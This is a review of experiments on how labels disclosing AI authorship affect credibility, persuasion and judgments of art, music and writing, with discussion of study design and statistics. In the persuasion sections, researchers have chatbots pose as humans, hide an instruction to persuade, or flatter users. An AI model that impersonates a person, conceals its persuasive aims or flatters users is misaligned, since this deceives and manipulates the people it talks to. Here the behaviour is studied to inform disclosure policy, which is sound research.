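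Researchers need a belief check, a question asking participants who or what they think produced the content. They should normally ask it after measuring the main outcomes, so that it doesn't prompt participants to think about AI beforehand. A "not sure" option or a confidence rating helps separate beliefs from guesses.

A belief check differs from a memory test because participants can remember a label without believing it. Nahar and colleagues asked participants which label they had seen, and 82.2% answered correctly. But when asked how they thought the comments had been written, some participants doubted the label. Some who had read that a human wrote the comments suspected AI because the writing seemed too polished, and some who had read that AI wrote them inferred a human author from the typos.

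Nahar and colleagues described the themes in these answers but did not report how many readers in each group suspected AI, which leaves an important result unexplained. Readers without a label judged the flawed comments about as harshly as readers who saw the AI label. They may have assumed that AI wrote the comments, or they may have had no author in mind and just noticed the bad logic. Distrust of secrecy is a less likely explanation because readers in the unlabelled group had no reason to think anyone was withholding a label, although 461 of the 505 participants later ranked undisclosed sources last.

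### When the label hardly changes what people believe

Adena and colleagues found that labelling the AI image raised the share of people who thought it was AI-made from 45.8% to 51.6%, an increase of 5.8 percentage points. If believing an image is AI-made lowers newsletter sign-ups by 10 percentage points, the label would lower them by only about 0.6 points (0.058 × 10), because it changed so few people's beliefs.

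The actual sign-up rates were 37.0% without the label and 37.2% with it. With about 700 people in each group, the experiment was far too small to detect a difference of 0.6 points. The result is useful to a publisher who wants to know whether a small line of text under a picture will drive away many readers, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of believing that a picture is AI-made.

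Researchers can try to estimate the effect of belief by dividing the label's effect on the outcome by its effect on belief, which is the simplest form of instrumental variables. Adena and colleagues used this method to compare the AI label with the photographer's credit. The AI label raised the share who believed the picture was AI-made by 5.8 points and the credit lowered it by 4.3 points, a difference of about 10 points. The AI label raised sign-ups by 0.2 points and the credit raised them by 2.8 points, a difference of −2.6 points. Dividing −2.6 by 0.10 gives an estimate that believing in an AI origin lowers sign-ups by about 26 points. But if the four groups were equally large, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −95 to +45 points, so the estimate is too imprecise to be useful.

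The method did show a statistically significant negative effect on ratings of the publisher's quality. But it assumes that the labels affected those ratings only by changing beliefs about whether the image was AI-made. That is doubtful here, because a credit to a news agency could make a publisher look more professional to someone who never thought about AI.

When an AI label is too weak, strengthening it works better than using more sophisticated statistics. Researchers can place the label where people must read it, repeat it, and run a small pilot to check whether participants believe it.

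### Why analysts should not sort people by their guesses

Beliefs about whether the content was AI-made are not randomly assigned, so people who thought it was may differ in many other ways from people who didn't. This is a problem if analysts ignore the label and compare the two groups, as they may be tempted to do when the label changes few beliefs.

Adena and colleagues divided participants by whether they had correctly identified the picture's origin. The AI image lowered sign-ups by about 10 points among those who were right and raised them by about 10 points among those who were wrong. The researchers conclude that beliefs drive behaviour and that an AI image helps a publisher when people don't notice it is AI-generated.

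The same pattern can appear when neither the picture nor the belief has any effect. In an invented example, half of the participants are suspicious people who call every picture AI-made, and 32% of them sign up. The other half are trusting people who call every picture real, and 42% of them sign up. Both rates stay the same whichever picture people see.

- Among those who are right, the people who saw the AI image are all suspicious (32%) and the people who saw the photograph are all trusting (42%). The AI image seems to lower sign-ups by 10 points.
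- Among those who are wrong, the people who saw the AI image are all trusting (42%) and the people who saw the photograph are all suspicious (32%). The AI image seems to raise sign-ups by 10 points.

Sorting people by the accuracy of their guesses can produce the reversal even when beliefs have no effect. The reversal is therefore not evidence that beliefs had an effect in the real experiment, though they may have had one.

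Liking a picture can also shape people's guesses about whether a human or AI made it. In the online picture test that Chen and colleagues analysed, people were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. That figure adjusts for how human the picture looked to everyone else and how often each person answered "human". The association was almost the same for AI-made and human-made favourites, so people were not simply recognising human work.

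People may like a picture more because they believe a human made it, the reverse may be true, or some intention they sensed in the picture may have affected both answers. Asking for the rating first doesn't show which explanation is right, because a reader can suspect who wrote a poem from its first line, well before rating it. In Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, readers rated each poem before guessing its author. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that each extra point of quality went with an 11.5-point higher chance of the answer "human".

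In the same data, poems that readers guessed were written by a human scored 0.89 points higher than poems the same readers guessed were written by AI. The label effect, measured by random assignment, was 0.81 points. If readers tended to guess that a human wrote the poems they liked, a gap of 0.89 could appear even if beliefs about the author changed nobody's rating, so the gap does not confirm the label effect. Chen and colleagues rightly compare the two figures only for scale.

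People's guesses also vary with their opinion of AI art. Among people whose favourite was AI-made, 80% of those with the lowest opinion of AI art believed a person had made it, compared with 56% of those with the highest opinion. Sorting these people by whether they recognised their favourite as AI-made would therefore put a larger share of AI art's admirers than of its critics in the group that did.

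Excluding participants who fail a check is another way of sorting them, and the remaining groups might no longer be comparable. In the comment experiment, only 67% of those who saw "AI with human assistance" remembered the label correctly, compared with 88% for "human with AI assistance". Nahar and colleagues handled this well by keeping everyone in the main analysis and reporting the analysis with exclusions as a supplement. Most results held after exclusions, but the overall rating was no longer statistically significantly higher for commenters labelled "human with AI assistance" than for those labelled "AI with human assistance".

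A belief check can show whether a label worked and how much people guessed without it. The main comparison should still include everyone in their randomly assigned group.

### When expectations change the experience

A placebo study of AI works like a drug trial with a dummy pill. Researchers describe the same system or picture in different ways, or tell people that AI is helping when it isn't. In the study of a computer input device discussed earlier, believing that AI was helping raised only people's expectations.

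Expectations can also change the experience itself. In an experiment described in the face paper, Eiserbeck and colleagues showed people real photographs of faces and said that some were AI-generated. When viewers believed a smile was fake, the early signs of an emotional response in their brain activity largely disappeared. Their response to angry faces did not change. The face paper's own experiment found no sign that labels altered a later brain response linked to emotion. It found small effects on two earlier responses, but the intervals for both include zero, so the evidence for them is weak.

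If a label makes a smile seem less warm, it has changed how viewers experience the picture as well as how they rate it. The crossed design still estimates the label effect correctly, but it can't show how much of that effect comes from a changed experience and how much from a changed judgment of the same experience. Some researchers therefore add measures such as brain activity and eye movements.

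In a conversation, the label can also change the content. Someone who believes they are talking to a person may write longer messages or confide more, and the chatbot will then reply differently. Randomising the label therefore doesn't keep the content the same, even if every participant uses the same chatbot. Researchers can keep it the same by having participants read a recorded conversation, but then the participants are no longer taking part in one.

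### Showing that an effect is small

Many experiments with AI labels find no statistically significant effect. This does not show that the label has no effect, because a study that is too small can miss even large effects.

In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.3 points in either direction. They then run two tests, one of whether the data rule out an effect of +0.3 or more, and one of whether the data rule out an effect of −0.3 or less. If the data rule out both, the researchers can say that any effect is too small to matter. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this happens when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.3 and +0.3.

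Long and colleagues also had people rate the trustworthiness of the person in each portrait on a scale from 1 to 9. The AI caption lowered this rating by 0.05 points, which was not significant, with a 90% interval from about −0.24 to +0.14. The caption would pass an equivalence test with a bound of 0.3 points but fail one with a bound of 0.1. Researchers must therefore choose the bound before they see the data, because otherwise they could pick one that gives the answer they want.

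The average effect passed the test, but the caption may still have affected trust for one or both kinds of portrait. According to the model's estimates, the AI caption lowered trust by about 0.27 points for people in real photographs and raised it by about 0.16 points for people in AI portraits. This interaction narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), so it could be chance or a real pattern hidden by averaging. Finding out which would take far more participants.

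### How many people it takes

A study's power is the probability that it will find a statistically significant effect if there is a true effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. To compare two equal groups, with one rating per person, they need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a label effect of 0.2 SD, n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392 people per group, or 784 in all.

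A crossed design can estimate both the average label effect and the average content effect with this power using the same 784 people, 196 in each of its four cells, because every participant counts towards both estimates.

Detecting an interaction takes many more people. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines the random error of four averages instead of two, and the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Interactions are also often smaller than the effects they modify. For an interaction of 0.1 SD, n = 4 × 7.84 / 0.01 = 3,136 people per cell, or 12,544 in all, which is sixteen times as many as the simple label effect required.

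Collecting several ratings from each person reduces these numbers somewhat, but the gap remains. With 817 people and three ratings each, Long and colleagues could reliably detect an average effect on picture quality of about 0.2 points, but an interaction had to be about 0.4 points, nearly three times the size of the label effect they found. Their estimate of the interaction has a 95% interval from about −0.18 to +0.39 points, so the AI caption could plausibly have lowered the quality ratings of real photographs much more than those of AI portraits, or somewhat less. The lack of a significant interaction therefore does not establish their conclusion that the effects of the portrait and the caption simply add up.

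## What disclosure does to AI persuasion

Lawmakers who want AI-made messages labeled often hope the label will make people more critical and therefore harder to persuade. Testing this means measuring how far people change their minds with and without the label, rather than how much they trust or like the message.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 people. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on attitudes or behaviour, though AI did less to change people's intentions. Those experiments predate the chatbots in the studies below.

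### One argument under three labels

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose policies that people rarely discuss, so that readers would be open to persuasion. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, according to the paper's 2025 preprint, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. They told some readers that an "expert AI model" had written the text, told others that a policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author.

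Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96). The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it.

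This result is more informative than the experiment with news pictures, where a label changed few beliefs, because most people here believed the labels. In a belief check, 92% of readers who saw a label named the author it gave. About 95% of those who saw the AI label thought AI had written the message, compared with 31% of readers without a label. If believing that AI wrote the message had halved its effect, the AI label would have reduced the average shift by about 3 points (0.64 × 4.9), but the interval rules out a loss that large.

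The comparison with the human label is less conclusive. Gallegos and colleagues call the effects "nearly equivalent", but they did not run an equivalence test, and the interval for the AI label's effect includes a reduction of more than a quarter of the average shift. When they removed readers who disbelieved their label, the gap grew to 1.82 points and narrowly missed significance. This removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Gallegos and colleagues point out that the comparison with no label matters more for a labelling law, because human writing would normally appear without a label.

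The researchers' AI label also praised the AI as an expert, and their messages relied on evidence, so a plain "AI-generated" label on an emotional appeal might have a larger effect. Older readers moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one, but age was one of five characteristics the researchers examined, so this finding needs replication.

### When people think a chatbot is a person

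To test whether knowing about the AI matters in a live conversation, researchers need some participants to believe they are talking to a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert", and also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a human-like tone.

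People's confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and their confidence in other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the description of the speaker nor the tone made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot persuades through facts and evidence, no matter who people think is presenting them.

The weak point is the word "expert", which doesn't clearly mean a human. When participants in the expert group later commented on the conversation, 45% clearly described a person, 21% suspected an AI and 34% wrote too little to tell. If many people in both groups thought they were talking to AI, the groups' results would have differed little even if that belief mattered. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), although the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their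 mind.

A later experiment did find that disclosure made a difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the US and UK who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and who then debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew that it was AI, while the researchers told others that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and added artificial delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this believable. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points among people who knew it was AI and by 12.9 points among those told it was human, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

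The size of that gap depends on who stayed in the analysis. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the human group. If those 87 had moved by 7 points, like the people in the AI group, including them would have reduced the gap from 5.9 points to about 4. If they hadn't moved at all, the gap would have been less than 2 points. They resembled the other participants in age, education and initial belief, but people who see through a deception may be harder to persuade.

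The two experiments also differ in topic and date. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people rely more on the source when the subject is their own health, and that they have grown warier of chatbots. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

People's guesses about whether they debated an AI suggest the opposite effect, but they are weak evidence. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports that people who thought they had debated an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view. The researchers warn that this is only a correlation. People may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because the arguments had persuaded them.

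### Disclosing the chatbot's aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested labels in a more ordinary situation, in which the chatbot doesn't pretend to be human. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The invitation presented the chat as outreach by a campaign for the policy. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. They chose policies on which an earlier study had found large effects, so that there would be persuasion for a label to reduce.

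One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat, with the EU's official badge for AI-generated content, explaining that their partner was a chatbot. A banner repeated the notice during the conversation. The remaining group saw the same card plus the position the chatbot would argue for, a statement that it aimed to change their opinion, and its instructions, including the one to hide that aim. The chatbot had no information about which card people had seen, so it couldn't adapt.

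| | No label | AI label | AI label and aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy, in points out of 100 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Knew afterwards that their partner was an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Used phrases of open disagreement in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label changed the shift in people's views by 0.06 points after adjustment for their starting views, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set an equivalence bound of 3.7 points before the study, so they could conclude that any effect of the label was smaller than that. People hadn't overlooked the label, since 97.8% of the group remembered it afterwards.

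The label failed because almost everyone already knew the chatbot was AI. It raised the share who recognised this from 98% to 99%. Even if learning this eliminated the whole 12.6-point effect for the additional 1%, the average shift would fall by only about 0.13 points, far too little for the experiment to detect.

The result therefore doesn't show that knowing you are talking to an AI has no effect on persuasion. Nearly everyone in all three groups knew, so any effect of that knowledge was part of all three averages. Measuring that effect requires a group of people who believe they are talking to a human, as in the experiments by Boissin and Ballot and their colleagues.

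Disclosing the chatbot's aim, by contrast, gave people new information and cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw the aim found the conversation more manipulative and thought of more counterarguments, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, so leaving early doesn't explain why they were less persuaded.

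Participants who read the card still moved by 6.3 points. Demand characteristics may account for some of the reduction, because a person who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. But these participants also disagreed openly about twice as often during the chat, which suggests that the card changed how they argued as well as how they answered the final questions. The experiment can't show which part of the card mattered, because the same people saw the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim.

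### General warnings and accusations of bias

A less specific warning can work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans in total talked with a chatbot that tried to change their political views. A brief warning that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively, reduced belief change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%) without significantly lowering trust in generative AI as a whole. A school or a website could give this warning without knowing any particular chatbot's instructions.

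An accusation of political bias also weakens persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 argued for the view that most academic economists hold. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

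Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less persuasion (16% to 40%). Among people who had firmly held the misconception, the share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. In the transcripts, people who read this warning wrote and argued more.

These warnings may work because they undermine people's belief that AI is neutral. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people read identical arguments against their own position, which the researchers attributed to AI for some people and to a human for others. People who thought the argument came from AI were more open to it, more willing to share it and less hostile towards the other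 side. Tormala attributes this to people seeing AI as well informed, unbiased and uninterested in persuading them. Labelling a message as AI-written leaves that impression intact, whereas a notice about the chatbot's aim contradicts it.

People can be open to an argument without accepting it, so these findings don't conflict with Gallegos and colleagues' study, which found no label effect. They fit less well with the COVID-19 experiment, where participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human. However, Ballot and colleagues asked about neutrality after the debate, and people may have been kinder in judging a partner who had persuaded them.

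Reducing persuasion is not always a benefit. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed their chatbot to be truthful, and the warning made people keep more of their misconceptions. To find out whether a warning makes people more discerning or just more stubborn, researchers would have to compare its effects on sound and misleading arguments.

### Warnings about flattery

Warnings have worked less well against chatbots that flatter people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw no banner, and others saw "This chatbot is AI, not human". Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, and one added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

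The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 SD. The warnings did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Ibrahim and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that warnings change perceptions of the chatbot without reducing its influence. The strongest warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 SD, which was significant, and people's belief that they were in the right by a similar 0.09 SD, which was not. For that belief, the intervals for the two stronger warnings include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20 SD, so the study can't rule out an effect of 0.15 SD, the size the researchers had decided in advance would matter.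 Everyone also talked to the flattering chatbot, so there was no neutral conversation to show how much influence the warnings could have removed.

Still, the warnings probably did less than the notice about the persuasive chatbot's aim, which reduced persuasion by 0.25 SD. A warning that a chatbot "may agree with you" is vaguer than a notice stating the exact position it will defend. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on themselves. People who saw their warnings felt just as understood and cared for, and flattery may influence people through those feelings.

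### Headlines and posts

AI labels have clearer effects on headlines and social media posts, where researchers usually measure belief in a claim or willingness to share it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) describes two experiments. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as "AI-generated"*, the label made headlines less credible to the nearly 2,000 participants and less likely to be shared, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Participants distrusted the headlines when the researchers left the label unexplained or said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, but not when they said that AI had only improved the style. Without an explanation, readers apparently assumed that AI had done everything.

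The results are similar for images in posts. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered people's belief in the image's implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 SD, and their stated willingness to share the post by 0.15 and 0.11 SD.

The results differ from those for written arguments partly because the studies measured different outcomes, and people can distrust a source and still find its reasons convincing. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues' labels did not significantly change judgements of accuracy or willingness to share either. The type of content probably matters too. Readers can assess the reasons in an argument whoever wrote it. They have to take a headline on trust, and a picture of an event is evidence only if a camera recorded it, so information about the source is more relevant. An experiment could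 test this explanation by presenting the same claim as a bare headline and as a full argument, with the same labels.

Making readers more sceptical doesn't necessarily make them better at telling true from false. In 2024, researchers in China showed 433 people eight posts about health, four accurate and four false, and randomly added a red notice that AI had generated the text. The notice made accurate posts seem less credible, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and false posts seem more credible. The researchers suggest that this is because people see AI as objective but cold. A simpler possibility is that the notice made people less certain. The researchers had selected accurate posts that pilot readers found credible and false posts that pilot readers doubted, so less certainty would have pulled both ratings towards the middle.

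### What people think of the campaign

Campaigns can lose approval by using AI even if their messages remain persuasive. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on an important issue. The researchers varied whether the contact came from a person or an AI chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

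On seven-point scales, using AI lowered the acceptability of the outreach by 0.58 points in the US and 0.55 in the UK, and opinions of the organisation behind it by 0.55 and 0.48 points. An openly persuasive purpose lowered both ratings by similar amounts and made people feel that the campaign threatened their freedom to hold their own opinion. But people were about as willing to talk to the AI as to a human campaigner. These are reactions to a description, and an actual conversation might change them.

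In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, the AI label did not make people judge the campaign more harshly. This doesn't rule out a penalty for using AI, because the people who saw no label also knew that the campaign was using it. Revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions lowered approval of the campaign's methods by 0.34 points out of 7 and increased support for penalising it. This disclosure therefore makes an honest campaign less persuasive and harms its reputation, which gives it a reason not to volunteer the information.

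### What the results imply for Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note. It requires providers of chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. It doesn't prescribe a design for the notice, and this duty doesn't require providers to disclose what the system is meant to achieve.

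When people already recognise a chatbot as AI, a notice saying so will probably do little to reduce its influence. It could matter more when a chatbot would otherwise pass for a person. If the difference Ballot and colleagues found is real, impersonation makes a chatbot considerably more persuasive, and a rule against it removes that advantage. People may also want to know whom they are talking to for reasons unrelated to persuasion. The chatbot experiments tested conversations, so they do not show whether labels are useful in a feed, where readers often can't tell who made something.

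Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose that persuasive chatbots should also disclose their aims and instructions. They base this on the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsor but doesn't cover chatbots. They acknowledge that an operator could misrepresent its aims, and argue that the disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Enforcement would be hardest for general-purpose chatbots with hidden instructions, like the one in the eight-week experiment. A general warning like Orchinik and Rand's doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, but it may also make people resist accurate information.

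The effect of seeing such notices repeatedly is largely untested. In all the chatbot experiments described here, people saw the notice in a single session. The 6.8-point reduction from disclosing the aim is therefore an immediate effect, and some of it may be due to novelty. By their fiftieth conversation, people might click past the card without reading it, or might have become better at recognising the techniques it describes. DiGiuseppe and Robison likewise call for tests of repeated, real-world use.

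The penalty for campaigns that use AI could change too. Some of it may arise because receiving a political message from a machine feels strange, and that part would fade as the practice became common. But people in both countries objected particularly strongly that this is not how campaigns should operate, and someone who thinks campaigning is a job for people could still object after years of hearing from chatbots.

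## What an AI label does to the reception of art, music and writing

Many people care about the person behind a painting or a poem, so learning that AI made one could matter more to them than learning that AI wrote an argument. Most experiments on art and writing find that an AI label lowers ratings. Whether this effect will last depends on its cause.

The broadest evidence on visual art comes from de Rooij's (2025) *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis of experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024. The experiments compared responses to art that people believed AI had made with responses to art that had a human label or no label. De Rooij grouped the results by the kind of judgement people made.

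| Judgement | Studies | Results pooled | Average effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, such as intent, skill and creativity | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |
| Emotion and value, such as beauty, awe and liking | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Perception, such as colour and shape | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |

By a common convention, a small effect is about 0.2 SD and a moderate one about 0.5 SD. An AI label apparently affects how people judge a picture's meaning and the skill that went into it more than how much they like it.

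Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, presents the results on colour and shape as a change in basic visual processing. Six studies are weak evidence for that, and people may instead give lower ratings on every quality to a picture they like less. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* describes an experiment in which 119 people rated 28 randomly labelled images on qualities that included brightness, skill and likeability. The ratings were so closely correlated that they almost amounted to a single score. The AI label lowered that score by 0.18 points, with larger drops for how skilful (0.30) and how expensive (0.45) the images seemed.

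That experiment's effect size of 0.51 can't be compared directly with an effect of 0.2 SD from an experiment in which each person sees one label. Every participant saw both labels, and 0.51 is the average gap between the labels relative to how much that gap varied from person to person.

De Rooij found that the penalty varied widely between studies and was stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. Pictures of recognisable things had a smaller penalty than abstract ones in judgements of meaning, but a larger one in emotional response. De Rooij also told Dolan that many of the experiments presented AI as an autonomous artist, whereas artists mostly use it as a material. Some participants may have been reacting to the idea of a machine replacing artists, which might never occur to a gallery visitor.

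### Why an age gap is not a trend

The penalty was also weaker among younger people, which de Rooij sees as a possible generational shift. An age difference at one time can't show whether the penalty is fading. In an invented example, the penalty in 2024 is 0.4 SD among 60-year-olds and 0.1 SD among 20-year-olds. If each generation keeps its attitude, the average will fall over several decades as older people die, without anyone getting used to AI art. If people care more about authorship as they age, today's 20-year-olds will reach 0.4 SD by age 60 and the average won't change. The penalty is a novelty effect only if it is weaker among the young because they have seen more AI art, in which case it could fall within a few years at every age.

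Meta-analyses also usually compare the average ages of whole samples, and young samples are often students in a laboratory. The differences between age groups and between online and laboratory studies could therefore partly overlap. Young people in a laboratory still show the penalty, however. In *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues had 60 Chinese students with an average age of 21 rate 80 AI-made paintings in a laboratory. The students rated the paintings labelled as AI-made lower on creativity, beauty, refinement and liking.

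Repeating the same experiment every few years would let researchers compare the responses of people born in the same decade when tested at different dates, and of people of the same age born in different decades.

### Sixteen experiments with writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, each person read one text by ChatGPT and was told that either AI or a human had written it. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. If the average rating is near 5 on a seven-point scale, that is about 0.3 points. Prestige can't explain the gap, since after the first experiment the human author was described only as "a participant in a prior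 study".

The researchers tried many ways of changing the penalty. They compared poetry with prose, sad texts with happy ones, and human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge artistry and others objective quality. Some read an article about AI's emotional abilities beforehand, and some saw an AI presented with a name, a gender and a picture. None of this reliably changed the penalty.

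A few of these changes seemed to matter in one experiment but not in later ones. In one experiment, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens. In a repeat with 3,510 people, that difference disappeared, and stories about animals had a larger penalty. Giving the AI a human personality increased the penalty in one experiment and made no significant difference in the next two.

These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because interactions are hard to detect. One of the experiments on the AI's personality had 908 people in four groups. If the usual penalty is about 0.2 SD, an experiment of that size would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a change that removed the penalty completely. So although nobody has found a remedy, some of the changes tested might still help.

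The last experiment used five prize-winning short stories from competitions held between 2018 and 2022, which people had presumably written without AI. Ratings fell by 0.390 points in the group told that a person had written the story using an AI model, and by 0.393 when the label credited AI alone. These readers apparently gave no credit for the human contribution, unlike the readers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, who treated comments by a "human with AI assistance" much like comments by a human.

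An AI label may lower ratings without changing what readers do. In one of the 16 experiments, the label had no significant effect on whether people would give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text. In separate research with 654 people, an AI label lowered ratings of a short story but not the time people spent reading it or what they would pay to finish it.

### What "persistent" means

Raj and colleagues call the penalty persistent because it held when they changed the text, question and label, but they did not follow anyone over time. Each participant typically rated one text once, so the experiments recorded 27,491 immediate reactions and did not test whether the penalty fades as people get used to AI labels.

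The penalty was still there when the series of experiments ended, more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The series had begun four months after the release, so this is some indirect evidence against a novelty effect that fades within months of a technology's arrival. But the texts, labels and rating scales changed along the way, so the series can't show a trend, and even by the end many participants had probably read little fiction they knew was AI-written.

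In March 2023, the researchers found that the AI label's penalty fell mainly on poems written in the first person. In a later experiment with prose, it affected first-person and third-person stories alike. They suggest that the difference might reflect the change from poetry to prose, the newer model's better writing, or the fading novelty of ChatGPT.

Novelty may have made AI writing look better at first, with the penalty spreading as the excitement wore off. The 2023 preprint *Art-ificial Intelligence* reports a result that fits this idea. When 1,383 people read short pieces about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart or the Mona Lisa, the AI label made no meaningful difference to their ratings, whether the piece was fact or fiction. But the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.15 SD or larger. The penalty for poems was between 0.14 and 0.18 SD, so the experiment could have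 narrowly missed a penalty of the same size for stories. The researchers' published series leaves out a pilot experiment that included non-fiction, though they say including it would barely change the overall result.

### A null result in short fiction

Todasco and Cesare also found no reliable penalty in their experiment with two very short stories. On an index that combined creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories averaged 4.72 out of 7 with a human author's name and 4.52, about 4% lower, with an AI's.

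The result is consistent with the 16 experiments. With 254 people in three groups, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more, and a 6.2% penalty would be about half that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from an AI advantage of about 0.24 points to a penalty of about 0.64. That range includes zero, a 6.2% penalty and a penalty twice as large.

The stories with no author's name scored lowest, at 4.37. Chance could explain this too, but the result fits poorly with the idea that readers assume a human author and rate the story higher for it.

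An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. People with a more favourable view of AI were much more willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written, while those with a less favourable view preferred to recommend stories with a human name. A magazine whose subscribers dislike AI could therefore face a penalty for labelling stories as AI-written.

### Awe, empathy and music

Some researchers have studied how art affects people, not just how people rate its quality. *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) describes five experiments by Michael White and Rebecca Ponce de Leon with more than 1,500 participants. In two art museums, visitors looked at AI-generated paintings of people such as miners and disaster survivors. Visitors who thought an artist called Jamie Kendricks had made the paintings felt more empathy for the people shown than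 those who thought a program had. The same happened online with paintings that humans had actually made.

Passers-by in an office building lobby who believed that AI had painted a picture of disaster survivors reported less awe, and fewer of them donated part of their payment to charity. White and Ponce de Leon argue that the label reduces awe, which in turn reduces empathy. They randomised the label but not the awe, so something else may explain why people who felt less empathy also reported less awe. *Defending humankind* (2023) also found less awe under an AI label in four experiments with 1,708 people, and linked it to lower perceived creativity.

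The museum result shows that the penalty isn't confined to paid online panels. Awe depends partly on meeting something that doesn't fit one's existing ideas. In the last of the five experiments, people felt less of this challenge when they thought a painting was AI-made, although the novelty of a machine-made painting might be expected to increase it. Any excitement about the technology was too weak to make up for the loss.

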